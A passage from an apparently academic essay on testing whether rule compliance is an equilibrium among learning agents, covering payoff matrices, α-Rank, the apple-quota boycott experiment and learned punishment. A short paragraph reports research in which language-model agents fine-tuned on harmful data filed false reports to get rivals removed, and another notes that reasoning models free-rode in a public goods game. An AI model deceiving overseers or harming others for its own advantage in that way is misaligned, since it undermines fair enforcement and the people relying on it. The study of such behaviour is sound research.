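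The starting point therefore determines which equilibrium the analyst finds. A common choice is to give all strategies equal probability, here $p=0.5$, which leads to universal defection. An analyst who ran the solver only once from there would miss the equilibrium at universal compliance. Random starting points help, but only a third of them lead to compliance in this game. The solver reaches the mixed equilibrium only if it starts at exactly $p=2/3$, because the update moves away from that point on both sides.

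Starting from a pure profile is even worse, because the update multiplies the old probability, so a strategy that starts at zero stays there. If the solver starts a prisoner's dilemma at universal compliance, it stays there, even though universal compliance is not an equilibrium. The analyst should therefore always calculate the regret of the profile where the solver stops.

Sometimes it doesn't stop at all. Suppose two boats can comply and watch for violations, comply without watching, or defect. Watching costs a ton when the other boat complies, but protects some of the watcher's catch from a defector:

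| | Other watches | Other complies without watching | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comply and watch** | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| **Comply without watching** | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| **Defect** | 6 | 12 | 6 |

If the other boat watches, a boat does best to comply without watching, because watching lowers its payoff. If the other boat complies without watching, it does best to defect, and if the other boat defects, it does best to watch. In equilibrium, each boat watches with probability 1/3, complies without watching with probability 5/12, and defects with probability 1/4. But if replicator dynamics starts from any other mixture of the three strategies, it circles this equilibrium in widening loops and never reaches it.

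Wellman and colleagues report that replicator dynamics usually works on the empirical games that come up in practice, but they advise having a backup method. They cite Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), who recommend running both replicator dynamics and gradient descent from varied starting mixtures.

### Searching a matrix with empty cells

These methods need a payoff for every profile they consider, and a large game may have too many profiles to simulate. One option is to solve small parts of the game and then test the results against the strategies left out.

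A subgame keeps all the players but only some of the strategies. It is complete once the analyst has simulated every profile that uses only those strategies. The analyst solves each complete subgame, and its equilibria become candidates for the larger game. A candidate is refuted if a player can gain by switching to a strategy outside the subgame. It is confirmed once the analyst has simulated every such switch and found that none benefits the player who switches.

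Suppose the ten boats have a third option, exceeding the quota by a small amount. The game now has 66 distinct profiles. The original 11 form a complete subgame with three symmetric candidate equilibria: universal compliance, universal defection and the mixture at about 0.73. To test all three, the analyst needs ten more profiles, in which one boat slightly exceeds the quota and the other nine comply or defect in every possible proportion. If the small violator earns 12.5 among nine compliers, universal compliance is refuted, because the boat would have earned only 12 by complying. If it earns 5 among nine defectors, universal defection is confirmed, since it would have earned 6 by defecting.

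If the small violation also beats the mixture, the search procedure that Wellman and colleagues describe stops here, because it has a confirmed candidate and no unconfirmed ones left. It has used 21 of the 66 profiles. These do not include the profile in which everyone exceeds the quota slightly, which could also be an equilibrium. The procedure finds an equilibrium but may miss others. If no candidate had survived, it would have added the best deviation to the strategies of a refuted candidate, completed that larger subgame and tried again. In the worst case, this continues until the matrix is full.

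Minimum-regret-first search, which Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2008, looks for pure equilibria one profile at a time. For each simulated profile, the algorithm records the largest gain from any deviation simulated so far, which is a lower bound on the profile's regret. It then picks the profile with the smallest bound and simulates one of its untested deviations. Once all of a profile's deviations have been tested, the bound equals its regret.

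In the auction, a search might start with all three bidders at 0.7, each earning 22.0. Switching to 0.3 raises one bidder's payoff to 28.0, so the starting profile has a regret of at least 6.0 and the search moves to the new profile. There, a second bidder gains 14.2 by switching to 0.3, and then the third gains 22.6. With everyone at 0.3, only one deviation is still untested. Simulating it confirms that this profile is an equilibrium, and the search has then simulated five of the ten profiles. A less lucky order, in which bidders move to 0.5 before they move to 0.3, requires simulating eight. That longer search would have stopped with everyone at 0.5 if it had been set to accept any regret below 0.5.

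In the worst case, the number of cells an analyst must evaluate depends on how much regret is acceptable. For two-player games, Fearnley and colleagues showed that finding an exact equilibrium can require evaluating every cell. They also gave a short procedure for finding an approximate one. The analyst picks any strategy for player 1, finds player 2's best response to it, and then finds player 1's best response to that. In the resulting profile, player 2 plays its best response and player 1 plays each of its two strategies with probability one half. With 100 strategies per player, this requires evaluating 199 of the 10,000 cells. But either player might still gain up to half the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs by switching strategies, which is far too much for a useful claim about compliance.

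### Which equilibrium?

In the invented game with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, universal compliance and universal defection both pass the deviation test. A lone defector drops from 4 to 3, and a lone complier drops from 2 to 0. Game theorists have several criteria for comparing such equilibria, and in this game different criteria favor different equilibria.

Compliance is payoff-dominant, because both players earn 4 when they comply and only 2 when they defect. Defection is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two players and two strategies means it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either strategy. Against such an opponent, complying earns 2 on average and defecting earns 2.5. Equivalently, a player loses more by deviating alone from mutual defection (2) than from mutual compliance (1).

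An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given process of change leads to it. Under replicator dynamics, the population moves toward compliance if more than two thirds of it already complies, and toward defection if less than two thirds does. Trained agents may follow a different process, which may have different basins.

A change to the payoffs can enlarge a basin without changing the result of the deviation test. If a stronger penalty cut a lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1, complying would be better whenever $4p>p+2(1-p)$, so the threshold for $p$ would fall from 2/3 to 2/5. Both pure profiles would still be equilibria. Reporting only that compliance passes the test would therefore omit the main benefit of the stronger penalty, which is the larger basin for compliance.

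An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that can resist a small group of invaders. Imagine a large population that uses strategy $s$ and meets in random pairs. The strategy is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $s'$,

$$u(s,s)>u(s',s),\quad\text{or}\quad u(s,s)=u(s',s)\ \text{ and }\ u(s,s')>u(s',s').$$

For a strategy to resist invasion, invaders must do worse than residents against residents or, if they do equally well, worse than residents against other invaders. Complying and defecting both meet the first condition in the example. The mixture at 2/3 meets neither, because an invader who always complies earns as much against the mixture as the mixture does against itself, and earns 4 against another such invader, where a player using the mixture would earn about 3.67.

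This condition is most useful when compliance is a weak equilibrium. In the two-boat lake with a forfeit of exactly 2 tons, a lone defector earns 10, the same as it would by complying. Two defectors earn 6 each, while a complier facing a defector earns 4. A few defectors entering a compliant population would therefore do as well as the compliers against compliers, and better than them against other defectors. Universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium of this game, but complying is not evolutionarily stable.

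### Learners that settled for less

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) trained agents in a game with two such equilibria. Two agents move on a 5 by 5 grid with a stag and two plants. If both step onto the stag's cell together, each earns 25. An agent alone with the stag loses 1, and an agent that reaches a plant earns 2. The episode ends once both have received a reward. The game is a Stag Hunt because cooperation gives the highest reward but is risky if the other agent doesn't cooperate.

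They built eight variants by making the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement each either predictable or random. A stag that moves predictably walks towards the nearest agent. For each variant, they did five training runs of 4 million steps using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with each agent learning separately. In five variants, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, their combined reward rarely rose above 4, which is what two foragers earn together. The stag moved randomly in all three, but agents did learn to hunt in the fourth variant with a randomly moving stag.

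The agents in those three variants could learn to hunt if they had help. Yasir and colleagues first trained them with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step, then restored the normal rewards. The agents kept hunting and earned far more than foragers. This gave the researchers a set of hunting policies and a set of foraging policies for each variant, which they froze and paired in cross-play, averaging each cell over 5,000 episodes. These are the first agent's payoffs:

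| Agent starts / stag starts | Both hunt | Hunts alone | Forages alone | Both forage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed / fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| Random / fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| Random / random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 |

In every row, an agent does worse by foraging when its partner hunts and by hunting when its partner forages. Mutual hunting and mutual foraging are therefore both equilibria of these empirical games, and agents without the extra training ended up at the worse one. They stayed there after a search for better training settings and a further run of 12,000 iterations, compared with 1,000 in the main experiment.

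Yasir and colleagues argue that the foragers are at an equilibrium because they earn slightly less than 2 each. That alone isn't enough, because the payoff at one profile doesn't show what an agent would earn by deviating. A lone hunter's payoff drops to between 0.42 and 0.49, which is better evidence but covers only one kind of deviation. The reward rules also support the claim, because an agent whose partner heads straight for a plant could get the 25 only by accident, and the next best reward is 2.

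They also call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, but their own payoffs contradict this. In the first row of the table, an agent whose partner is equally likely to hunt or forage earns about 7.9 by hunting and 2.0 by foraging. Hunting is better in that row whenever the partner hunts with probability above about 0.10, and the thresholds for the other two rows are about 0.14 and 0.19. Replicator dynamics on these matrices would lead to hunting from most starting points.

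The mismatch probably arises because the matrices compare finished policies, whereas an untrained agent has to discover hunting by landing on a randomly moving stag at the same moment as its partner. Until then, it mostly experiences the penalty for being there alone. When Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their joint reward, it did about as badly in the same three variants. A single controller faces no dilemma, so the separate agents may have failed more because hunting is hard to discover than because a partner might defect. A large basin for compliance in the payoff matrix is therefore weak evidence that agents trained from scratch will end up complying.

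### What α-Rank computes

Learning dynamics can cycle or even be chaotic, and no known algorithm finds Nash equilibria efficiently in every game. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, therefore proposed scoring strategies by how long an evolving population would keep using them. Their method gives each player's role a population of $m$ individuals who all use the same strategy. Now and then, one individual tries another. If the newcomer's payoff exceeds the residents' by $\Delta$ (which may be negative), it takes over its population with probability

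$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

or $1/m$ if $\Delta=0$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs influence the outcome. These probabilities define a random walk over the profiles, and a profile's score is the share of time that the walk spends there in the long run. Analysts raise $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

The scores are unique, and the time needed to compute them grows with the cube of the number of profiles. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) used the scores in place of Nash equilibria to guide the training of poker agents. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies the method to joint policies in games that unfold over time.

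A profile with a low score can still pass the deviation test. In the game with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, mutual compliance is a strict equilibrium, but with $m=50$ and $\alpha=0.1$ the walk spends only about 0.7 per cent of its time there and over 99 per cent at mutual defection. A higher $\alpha$ makes the difference larger. Mutual compliance scores badly because the walk leaves it more easily than it leaves mutual defection.

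A high α-Rank score doesn't show that a profile is an equilibrium either. Omidshafiei and colleagues give the example of a biased rock-paper-scissors game whose Nash equilibrium uses the three strategies with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. α-Rank scores each strategy 1/3 because each can displace one of the others in an endless cycle, but no pure profile in that game is an equilibrium.

An analyst who has run α-Rank can also use its response graph to check whether universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium. The graph has a node for each pure-strategy profile and an arrow wherever one player could change strategy without lowering its own payoff. Universal compliance is a strict equilibrium exactly when no arrow leads out of its node.

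## What did the boycott experiment show about compliance?

In the apple game of Sun and colleagues, a lone defector gathers 78.6 more apples by breaking the quota than it would by complying. Sun and colleagues assume that no authority can fine agents, change the environment or alter how a defector learns. They can influence only the agents that already comply, which they assume make up at least 80 per cent of the group. They propose training these agents to keep apples away from any agent that has broken the quota.

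### How the boycott works

The method needs a detector that labels each agent compliant or defective based on its past actions or rewards. For the quota, the detector only needs to check whether an agent has taken more than three apples at a time. It makes no errors, and agents see its output as part of their observations.

Compliant agents then train on an altered reward. For agent $i$, the reward at each step is

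$$R_i' = R_i - B\times\frac{\sum_j D_j\,R_j^{\text{obs}}}{\sum_j D_j}$$

where $R_i$ is the number of apples agent $i$ gathers, $D_j$ is 1 if the detector has flagged agent $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $R_j^{\text{obs}}$ is the number of apples that agent $i$ sees agent $j$ gather. The fraction is the flagged agents' average take. The boycotting ratio $B$ sets how much it matters. With $B=2$ and one flagged agent, each apple that the defector gathers costs every compliant agent as much reward as losing two apples of its own. (When the detector flags nobody, the fraction is 0/0, and the whole term has to count as zero.)

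The formula doesn't take any apples from the defector. The compliant agents have to learn how to do that, for example by emptying the trees that the defector is likely to visit.

Each agent learns independently with Double Dueling DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. An agent sees the 5 by 5 patch of grid around it and the positions of all the other agents and apples. Sun and colleagues trained the agents for 30,000 episodes, then used the average number of apples gathered over another 100 episodes as the payoffs. These payoffs exclude the boycott term.

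### What the boycott costs each side

The first experiment has four compliant agents and one defector. When all five comply, each gathers 984.7 apples, so the last column below subtracts 984.7 from the defector's payoff:

| Boycotting ratio $B$ | Each complier | Defector | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 | +78.6 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 | +29.2 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | −93.0 |
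| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | −113.0 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | −166.7 |

Defecting stops being better than complying somewhere between $B=0.5$ and $B=1$. At $B=2$, the boycott leaves each complier with 66.1 fewer apples than it would gather next to a defector that nobody boycotts. The four compliers together lose 264.4 apples, more than the 245.3 the defector loses. At a ratio of 1, the four compliers lose only 106 apples in total and the defector loses 171.6, which is already enough to make defecting worse than complying.

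The boycotters still do well by the measure they trained on. If the detector flags the defector from the first step, a complier's altered return at $B=2$ is $909.9-2\times 818.0=-726.1$. It would have been $976.0-2\times 1{,}063.3=-1{,}150.6$ if the agents had behaved as they did without a boycott. Training gave these agents a goal that they pursue at the expense of their own harvest.

In the second experiment, a strong agent can collect five apples in one step, while a weak one needs two steps. Compliance is also harder to observe because the rule concerns how agents train. Each must use a reward that becomes −1 whenever the agent has earned more than 2 over the previous three steps, so that it learns not to be greedy. A strong agent defects by training on the ordinary reward. No simple check can reveal this, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise defectors from their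 sequences of rewards. The network was more accurate with longer sequences.

When everyone complies, weak agents gather 796.2 apples and strong ones 887.2. With a strong defector, the results are:

| Boycotting ratio $B$ | Each complier | Strong defector | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 795.5 | 1,110.0 | +222.8 |
| 0.5 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 | +157.8 |
| 1.0 | 777.8 | 969.0 | +81.8 |
| 1.5 | 762.2 | 869.6 | −17.6 |
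| 2.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 | −27.6 |

The incentive to defect is larger here, so the boycott has to be stronger, but strengthening it soon brings diminishing returns. When $B$ rises from 1.5 to 2, the defector loses another 10.0 apples and each complier loses another 59.1. Even then, the defector ends up only about 3 per cent worse off than if it had complied. The experiment tests only the strong agent's incentive to defect. Universal compliance is an equilibrium only if the weak agents also have nothing to gain by defecting, and none of them defected in these runs.

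Sun and colleagues recognise that a burdensome boycott may lead agents to stop complying. They compare the boycotting ratio to a tax rate, since a higher tax raises more money but encourages evasion, and they leave the question of how to balance these effects to future work.

### The payoff matrix

The third experiment is the one that uses empirical game-theoretic analysis. It has ten agents. Eight always comply, and the remaining two can each comply or defect. Sun and colleagues trained all ten afresh for each cell, first without a boycott and then with $B=2$. These are the payoffs to the two free agents:

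| First agent, second agent | Without boycott | With boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, comply | 728.1, 728.1 | 728.1, 728.1 |
| Comply, defect | 677.4, 935.0 | 683.1, 481.0 |
| Defect, comply | 935.0, 677.4 | 481.0, 683.1 |
| Defect, defect | 844.2, 844.2 | 677.8, 677.8 |

Without the boycott, an agent gains 206.9 by defecting if the other complies and 166.8 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both agents also earn more when they defect together (844.2) than when they comply together (728.1), so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma and the two agents have no conflict for a rule to resolve. If the quota prevents any harm, it is harm to something the matrix leaves out, such as the eight other agents or the future supply of trees, which is Sun and colleagues' reason for the quota.

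With the boycott, an agent that faces a complier earns 728.1 apples by complying and 481.0 by defecting, so mutual compliance is a strict equilibrium with a margin of 247.1 apples. An agent that faces a defector earns 683.1 by complying and 677.8 by defecting. Complying is better in both cases, so mutual compliance is the only equilibrium. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method moves the equilibrium from mutual defection to mutual compliance.

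The margin of 247.1 supports the claim that compliance is an equilibrium, but the claim that it's the *only* one rests on a margin of 5.3, which is less than 1 per cent of either payoff. Sun and colleagues give no error bars and don't state how many times they trained the agents for each cell. When nobody defects, the boycott term is zero and the two conditions are the same, so a separate training run for each would have given some idea of the noise. But both columns show 728.1, and two independent runs would be very unlikely to agree to the first decimal place, so the columns probably report the same run.

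Suppose the true gap is 5.3 apples in favour of defecting. Mutual defection would then be an equilibrium too, but a fragile one. If the two agents come from a pool in which a share $p$ complies, complying is better on average when

$$247.1\,p > 5.3\,(1-p),$$

which means $p>0.021$. Under replicator dynamics, compliance would spread from any starting point with more than about 2 per cent compliers. Even if defecting were better by 50 apples, the threshold would only be about 17 per cent. So for two free agents among eight fixed compliers, the sign of the small gap matters for the wording of the conclusion and much less for where the dynamics lead.

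The gap is small because a second defector helps the first one. A lone defector gathers 481.0, and two defectors gather 677.8 each. This is probably because the formula penalises compliers for the flagged agents' *average* take, so when there are two defectors, a boycotter gains only half as much by depriving one of them of an apple. There are also fewer boycotters per defector, since nine agents boycott a lone defector but only eight boycott a pair. A third defector would dilute the boycott further.

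### What the matrix implies for all ten agents

The ten-agent game has 11 distinct profiles, and the matrix covers the three with zero, one or two defectors. These are the only profiles possible under the assumption that at least 80 per cent of agents comply. Only some of the conclusions hold without that assumption.

Compliance by all ten agents passes the deviation test, since an agent that deviated alone would see its payoff drop from 728.1 to 481.0. The profile with one defector isn't an equilibrium because the defector would gain 247.1 by complying. The profile with two defectors isn't an equilibrium either, if the gap of 5.3 is real.

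The matrix does not rule out an equilibrium with three or more defectors. Its "mutual defection" entry means two defectors among eight compliers, not ten defectors. Testing whether universal defection is an equilibrium would require training a group of ten defectors and a group of nine defectors with one complier.

There is reason to expect universal defection to be stable even with the boycott, because if everyone defects, nobody carries out the boycott. An agent that switched to complying would have to keep to the quota and also spend effort boycotting nine others. In the two comparisons without a boycott, an agent lost 206.9 or 166.8 apples by keeping to the quota, and boycotting is unlikely to make up for that. This argument could fail, because trees die faster when more agents over-harvest, so an agent may gain nothing by defecting when all the others defect.

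The 2 per cent threshold also depends on the eight fixed compliers. The advantage of complying falls from 247.1 to 5.3 when one other agent defects. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls by the same amount again, to −236.5, when a second agent defects, and stays there however many more defect. If all ten agents came from the pool, compliance would then spread only when more than about 87 per cent of the pool already complied. The real threshold could be much lower or higher, and finding it would require results for the eight profiles that Sun and colleagues didn't run.

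Similar caution applies to the game without a boycott, where mutual defection is the equilibrium for the two free agents. It is unknown whether a third agent would then also want to defect, so the matrix doesn't identify any equilibrium of the ten-agent game.

### Complying without boycotting

In these experiments, an agent that keeps the quota also takes part in the boycott. A third option would be to keep the quota but leave the boycott to others. Sun and colleagues present the boycott as a new regulation, so an agent that ignores it is technically defective. But their quota detector checks only how many apples an agent takes, so it would never flag such an agent.

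If everybody complies, there is nobody to boycott, so an agent that complies without boycotting earns the same as the others (728.1 in the ten-agent game). Adding this option therefore turns universal compliance with boycotting from a strict equilibrium into a weak one. Once a defector appears, through exploration or error, the non-boycotter has the advantage of training only to gather apples for itself.

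Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because each agent is better off leaving the burden of enforcing the quota to the others. The first-order problem is that each agent is better off taking more than its quota while the others keep to theirs.

The five-agent experiment gives a rough estimate of how many agents must be willing to boycott for compliance to hold. A lone defector gathers 1,063.3 apples when none of the other four boycott it and 818.0 when all four do at $B=2$. If each boycotter reduces the defector's harvest by the same amount, the defector would gather about 1,002 apples with one boycotter and 941 with two. It would have gathered 984.7 by complying, so deterring it takes at least two boycotters. Deterring every agent, including the boycotters themselves, requires at least three of the five to be willing to boycott, so that two remain if one of them defects.

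Nothing keeps the number of boycotters at three. While everyone complies, an agent loses nothing by dropping the boycott, and an agent that has dropped it probably gains whenever a defector appears. Boycotters could therefore become rarer without any visible change in behaviour until only two were left, when agents would again gain by defecting. Complying and boycotting defectors is therefore not an evolutionarily stable strategy once agents can comply without boycotting.

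It remains uncertain how tempting it is to shirk the boycott. In the five-agent game, each complier would gain 66.1 apples if all four dropped the boycott together, but no run shows what one would gain by dropping it alone. In the ten-agent game, a complier facing a defector did slightly better with the boycott than without it, by 5.7 apples. Each agent may give up little by boycotting in a larger group, where more agents share the work, or the difference may be noise. If agents give up nothing by boycotting, there is no second-order problem to solve.

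### Agents that have to learn to punish

Sun and colleagues build the willingness to boycott into the reward, and later studies of learned enforcement have mostly done something similar. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), eight agents gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. In some conditions, eating this berry is taboo and makes the eater appear in a different colour to the other agents. An agent can fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target has broken a taboo, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, but the group as a whole still loses 20.

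Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because its effect comes too late for them to connect it with the berry. With the taboo, they first learned to punish violators and then learned to comply. The poison harms only the agent that eats it, so avoiding it was in each agent's interest anyway, and punishment mainly helped agents discover this. Köster and colleagues also ran a condition with a second taboo, on a harmless berry. This condition bears more directly on compliance, because agents had no reason to avoid that berry except punishment, and they still learned to avoid it. For part of the training, groups with the pointless taboo got more reward than groups with only the useful one, because they had more practice at punishing. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations in each of the two taboo conditions, so this finding has much better statistical support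 than the apple matrix.

However, as Köster and colleagues acknowledge, they gave agents a large reward for punishing and no penalty for failing to punish. The simulation shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it, but not who would provide that reward outside the simulation.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built the reward for punishing into the agent itself. Each agent sees every punishment in the group and trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the others will punish. It then receives a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group will punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else. In one game, the agents have to agree on which colour of berry to plant, and in the other, on which kind of pollution to clean up. Agents with the bonus got higher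 collective returns than agents without it in both games, over 20 training runs in the first and 10 in the second. The reported returns include the harm from being punished but not the bonus.

These norms are not always good. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent prefers, because of early random behaviour. The gains depended on freezing the classifier partway through training. When it kept learning, the collective return rose quickly and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once a violation is rare, the classifier may stop predicting that the group disapproves of it, and the violation can return. Every member of a group had the bonus, so the experiments don't show whether a single agent without it would earn more.

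Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, call such payments to the punisher clearly unrealistic. In their experiments, standard independent learners with a bare "punish" action often failed to cooperate. Paying agents to punish also failed when they ran Vinitsky and colleagues' agents in the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins and each loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Both agents punished everything to collect the bonus and never learned to collect coins.

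In the method Tang and colleagues propose, punishing lowers the punisher's own reward and earns it no bonus. Each agent learns which actions by others hurt it, punishes the more harmful ones more severely, and punishes less often if past punishment hasn't reduced defection. The method did better than the alternatives across four games, with five training runs each. They also offer a proof that agents using it will converge to cooperation in a repeated public goods game. In this game, each of five agents can put one unit into a pot, which is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, losing 0.4. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor by $\delta$, contributing is better when $4\delta>0.4$, or $\delta>0.1$.

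Like the apple matrix, the proof leaves out the option of contributing without punishing. Tang and colleagues subtract $b$, the amount an agent expects to spend on punishing others, from the payoffs to both contributing and not contributing, so it cancels. An agent that contributed but didn't punish would save $b$ and be better off than either. The method doesn't let agents make that choice, because a formula determines when they punish and their policies control only their other actions. In simulations with a fine of 0.2, the agents cooperated fully when punishing cost up to 0.4 and failed to when it cost 0.5 or more, although the proof implies that they would cooperate however much punishing cost.

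Language models have also had to choose whether to pay for enforcement. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents in a public goods game decide each round whether to join a group that allows sanctions. Members get 20 extra tokens and can spend one to take three from another member. Reasoning models tended to free-ride. *Internal vs. External* (2026) let agents deliberate about the rules of their own society in 30 runs across three environments. In about half the runs, the agents proposed penalties, always to be administered by the simulation or an overseer. They never proposed that agents should pay to punish one another.

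### When punishing pays too well

Agents can also gain from enforcement without any bonus. In the simulations of Ye and Steinhardt, agents can report one another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report permanently removes its target. The reporter benefits from losing a competitor whether or not the target broke a rule. Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". In one version, they were made bad by fine-tuning on unrelated harmful data such as insecure code. In two of the three environments, these fine-tuned agents filed so many false reports that compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. In the third, a shared fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt suggest is because reporting an over-harvester protects the reporter's own catch. They got better results by tracking the reliability of each agent's reports and penalising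 repeated false reports increasingly heavily. Their best mechanism halved the rate at which compliant agents were wrongly removed and caught as many violators.

The boycott in the apple game avoids this problem because its quota detector makes no errors and no agent can influence it. Sun and colleagues list the effect of detection errors as an open question, but their matrix permits a rough answer. A lone defector that the detector misses for a whole episode gathers 935.0 apples instead of 481.0, so a lone agent gains by defecting only if the detector misses it in more than about 54 per cent of episodes. The margin that keeps mutual defection from being an equilibrium is only 5.3, so mutual defection also becomes an equilibrium if two defectors escape together in more than about 3 per cent of episodes.

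False accusations do more damage. Suppose the detector flags compliers and defectors equally often, and a flagged agent gathers 481.0 apples whether or not it kept the quota. An unflagged agent gathers 728.1 if it complied and 935.0 if it defected. Defecting then yields more apples on average at any flagging rate below 100 per cent, however harsh the boycott is.

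## What if the profitable violation is missing from the matrix?

A payoff matrix tests compliance only against the violations that somebody put into it. Write $X_i$ for player $i$'s strategies in the empirical game and $S_i$ for all the strategies that the simulator allows. In this section a strategy is a fixed policy. For any given profile $\sigma$,

$$\max_{i,\;s'\in X_i}\big[u_i(s',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\big]\;\le\;\max_{i,\;s'\in S_i}\big[u_i(s',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\big].$$

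The regret that the analyst can calculate from the matrix is a lower bound on the regret in the underlying game. If no violation in the matrix is profitable, that is only provisional evidence that compliance is an equilibrium, and its strength depends on how hard the analyst searched for one that is.

An analyst can look for a missing violation by sampling strategies at random. Wright (2019) points out in *Stable Profiles in Simulation-Based Games via Reinforcement Learning and Statistics* that this can't put a ceiling on regret, because an unsampled strategy might have any payoff. It can only limit the chance that the next draw is profitable. If a fraction $p$ of draws are profitable, $N$ draws in a row all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. After 45 failures, an analyst can be 90 per cent confident that $p$ is below 5 per cent. Wright suggests that an analyst might want $p$ to be at most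 one in 10,000, so that even a resourceful agent would be unlikely to find a deviation. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 23,000 failures in a row, which may be feasible if each draw is a setting of a few parameters but not if each draw is a training run.

Wright calls a profile that passes such a test "probably almost stable". In a cybersecurity game, 93 per cent of the 97 runs of his search ended with such a profile. Another attempt to find a profitable deviation from one of these profiles would still have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.9 per cent on average.

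### Searching in both directions

Wellman and colleagues used a more directed search in their 2013 study of whether network nodes would follow a security protocol. The protocol, introduction-based routing, allows a node to connect to an unfamiliar node only through introductions by nodes that are already connected. Each node keeps a reputation score for each of its connections, adjusts the scores when it detects an attack or receives a report of one, and passes the reports on. A node can break the protocol by, for example, withholding reports or introducing any node that asks. Earlier simulations had shown that the network resists attack well if every node except the attackers follows the protocol. But a careful node sometimes refuses a connection that would have been valuable, so it might gain more by leaving the vigilance to other nodes.

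A strategy in this study is a list of settings, such as the reputation below which a node drops a connection and how much a bad report lowers a reputation. The researchers defined a region of these settings as compliant. They started with two to four strategies for each type of node, including the settings that the protocol's designers recommend and a policy that ignores reputations. A program then added more strategies.

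The program has two loops. The inner loop finds equilibria among the strategies already in the game, using the subgame search described earlier. The outer loop tests those equilibria against new strategies. It takes the most compliant equilibrium and searches for a defective strategy that some player would gain by adopting. It also takes the least compliant equilibrium and searches for a compliant strategy that some player would gain by adopting. If either search succeeds, the program adds the new strategy to the game and runs the inner loop again.

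The outer loop looks for a profitable deviation by making small changes to the settings of the strategies that players use in the equilibrium. It simulates each variant as a deviation by one player, runs more simulations of the best five, and makes further variants of the best two. It stops when the best payoff no longer rises. An equilibrium counts as closed once the search has found no profitable deviation for any type of node in either direction, though the researchers usually expected to run out of time first. Because the search moves in small steps, it can miss a profitable strategy that differs from the current ones in several settings at once.

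Looking only for violations would bias the result. In the two-boat lake where night fishing was profitable, a compliant boat that fished just before sunset left fewer fish for the night. An analyst who added new ways of fishing at night but no new ways of complying might have missed this strategy and concluded that compliance was less stable than it was.

### Three networks

In all the networks, clients and servers connect to internet service providers (ISPs), which connect to a few root nodes. The ISPs and roots only make introductions. Attackers follow fixed behaviour and are not players in the game.

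| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, excluding attackers | 4,956 | 633 | 2,045 |
| Players in the reduced game | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Targets of attack | Servers | Clients and servers | Clients and servers |
| Strategies, all roles together | 25 | 37 | 29 |
| Strategies the search generated | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Profiles simulated | 7,808 (36%) | 61,272 (2%) | 2,515 (23%) |
| Simulation runs | 778,000 | 2,566,000 | 54,000 |

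The work took a year and well over three million simulations, which covered 2 per cent of the strategy profiles. For each reported equilibrium, the program confirmed that no player could gain by switching to another strategy in the game. The unexplored 98 per cent could contain other equilibria.

In the first network, Wellman and colleagues found 11 approximate equilibria with a regret of at most 10, where payoffs generally exceed 100,000 for ISPs and roots and a million for clients and servers. In all 11, servers used the same compliant strategy, which the search had generated and which did significantly better than the designers' own settings. Compliance varied among the other nodes, which nobody attacked. Every client complied in one equilibrium and none did in several, so the share of all nodes that complied ranged from 1.0 to 99.3 per cent.

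In the second network, where attackers also targeted clients, all clients and servers complied in each of the 13 equilibria the study lists. ISPs and roots usually mixed compliant and noncompliant strategies. Full compliance was not an equilibrium in any of the networks. Wellman and colleagues suggest that once enough nodes comply, the network is safe enough that the rest don't need to.

The third network had a single equilibrium, in which clients complied and all the other nodes, including the servers, did not. That result depended on one client strategy, C33, which the search added in the last of its 33 rounds. Without C33, the only equilibrium looks quite different:

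| | Clients | ISPs | Roots | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C33 | Comply | Defect | Comply | Comply |
| With C33 | Comply | Defect | Defect | Defect |

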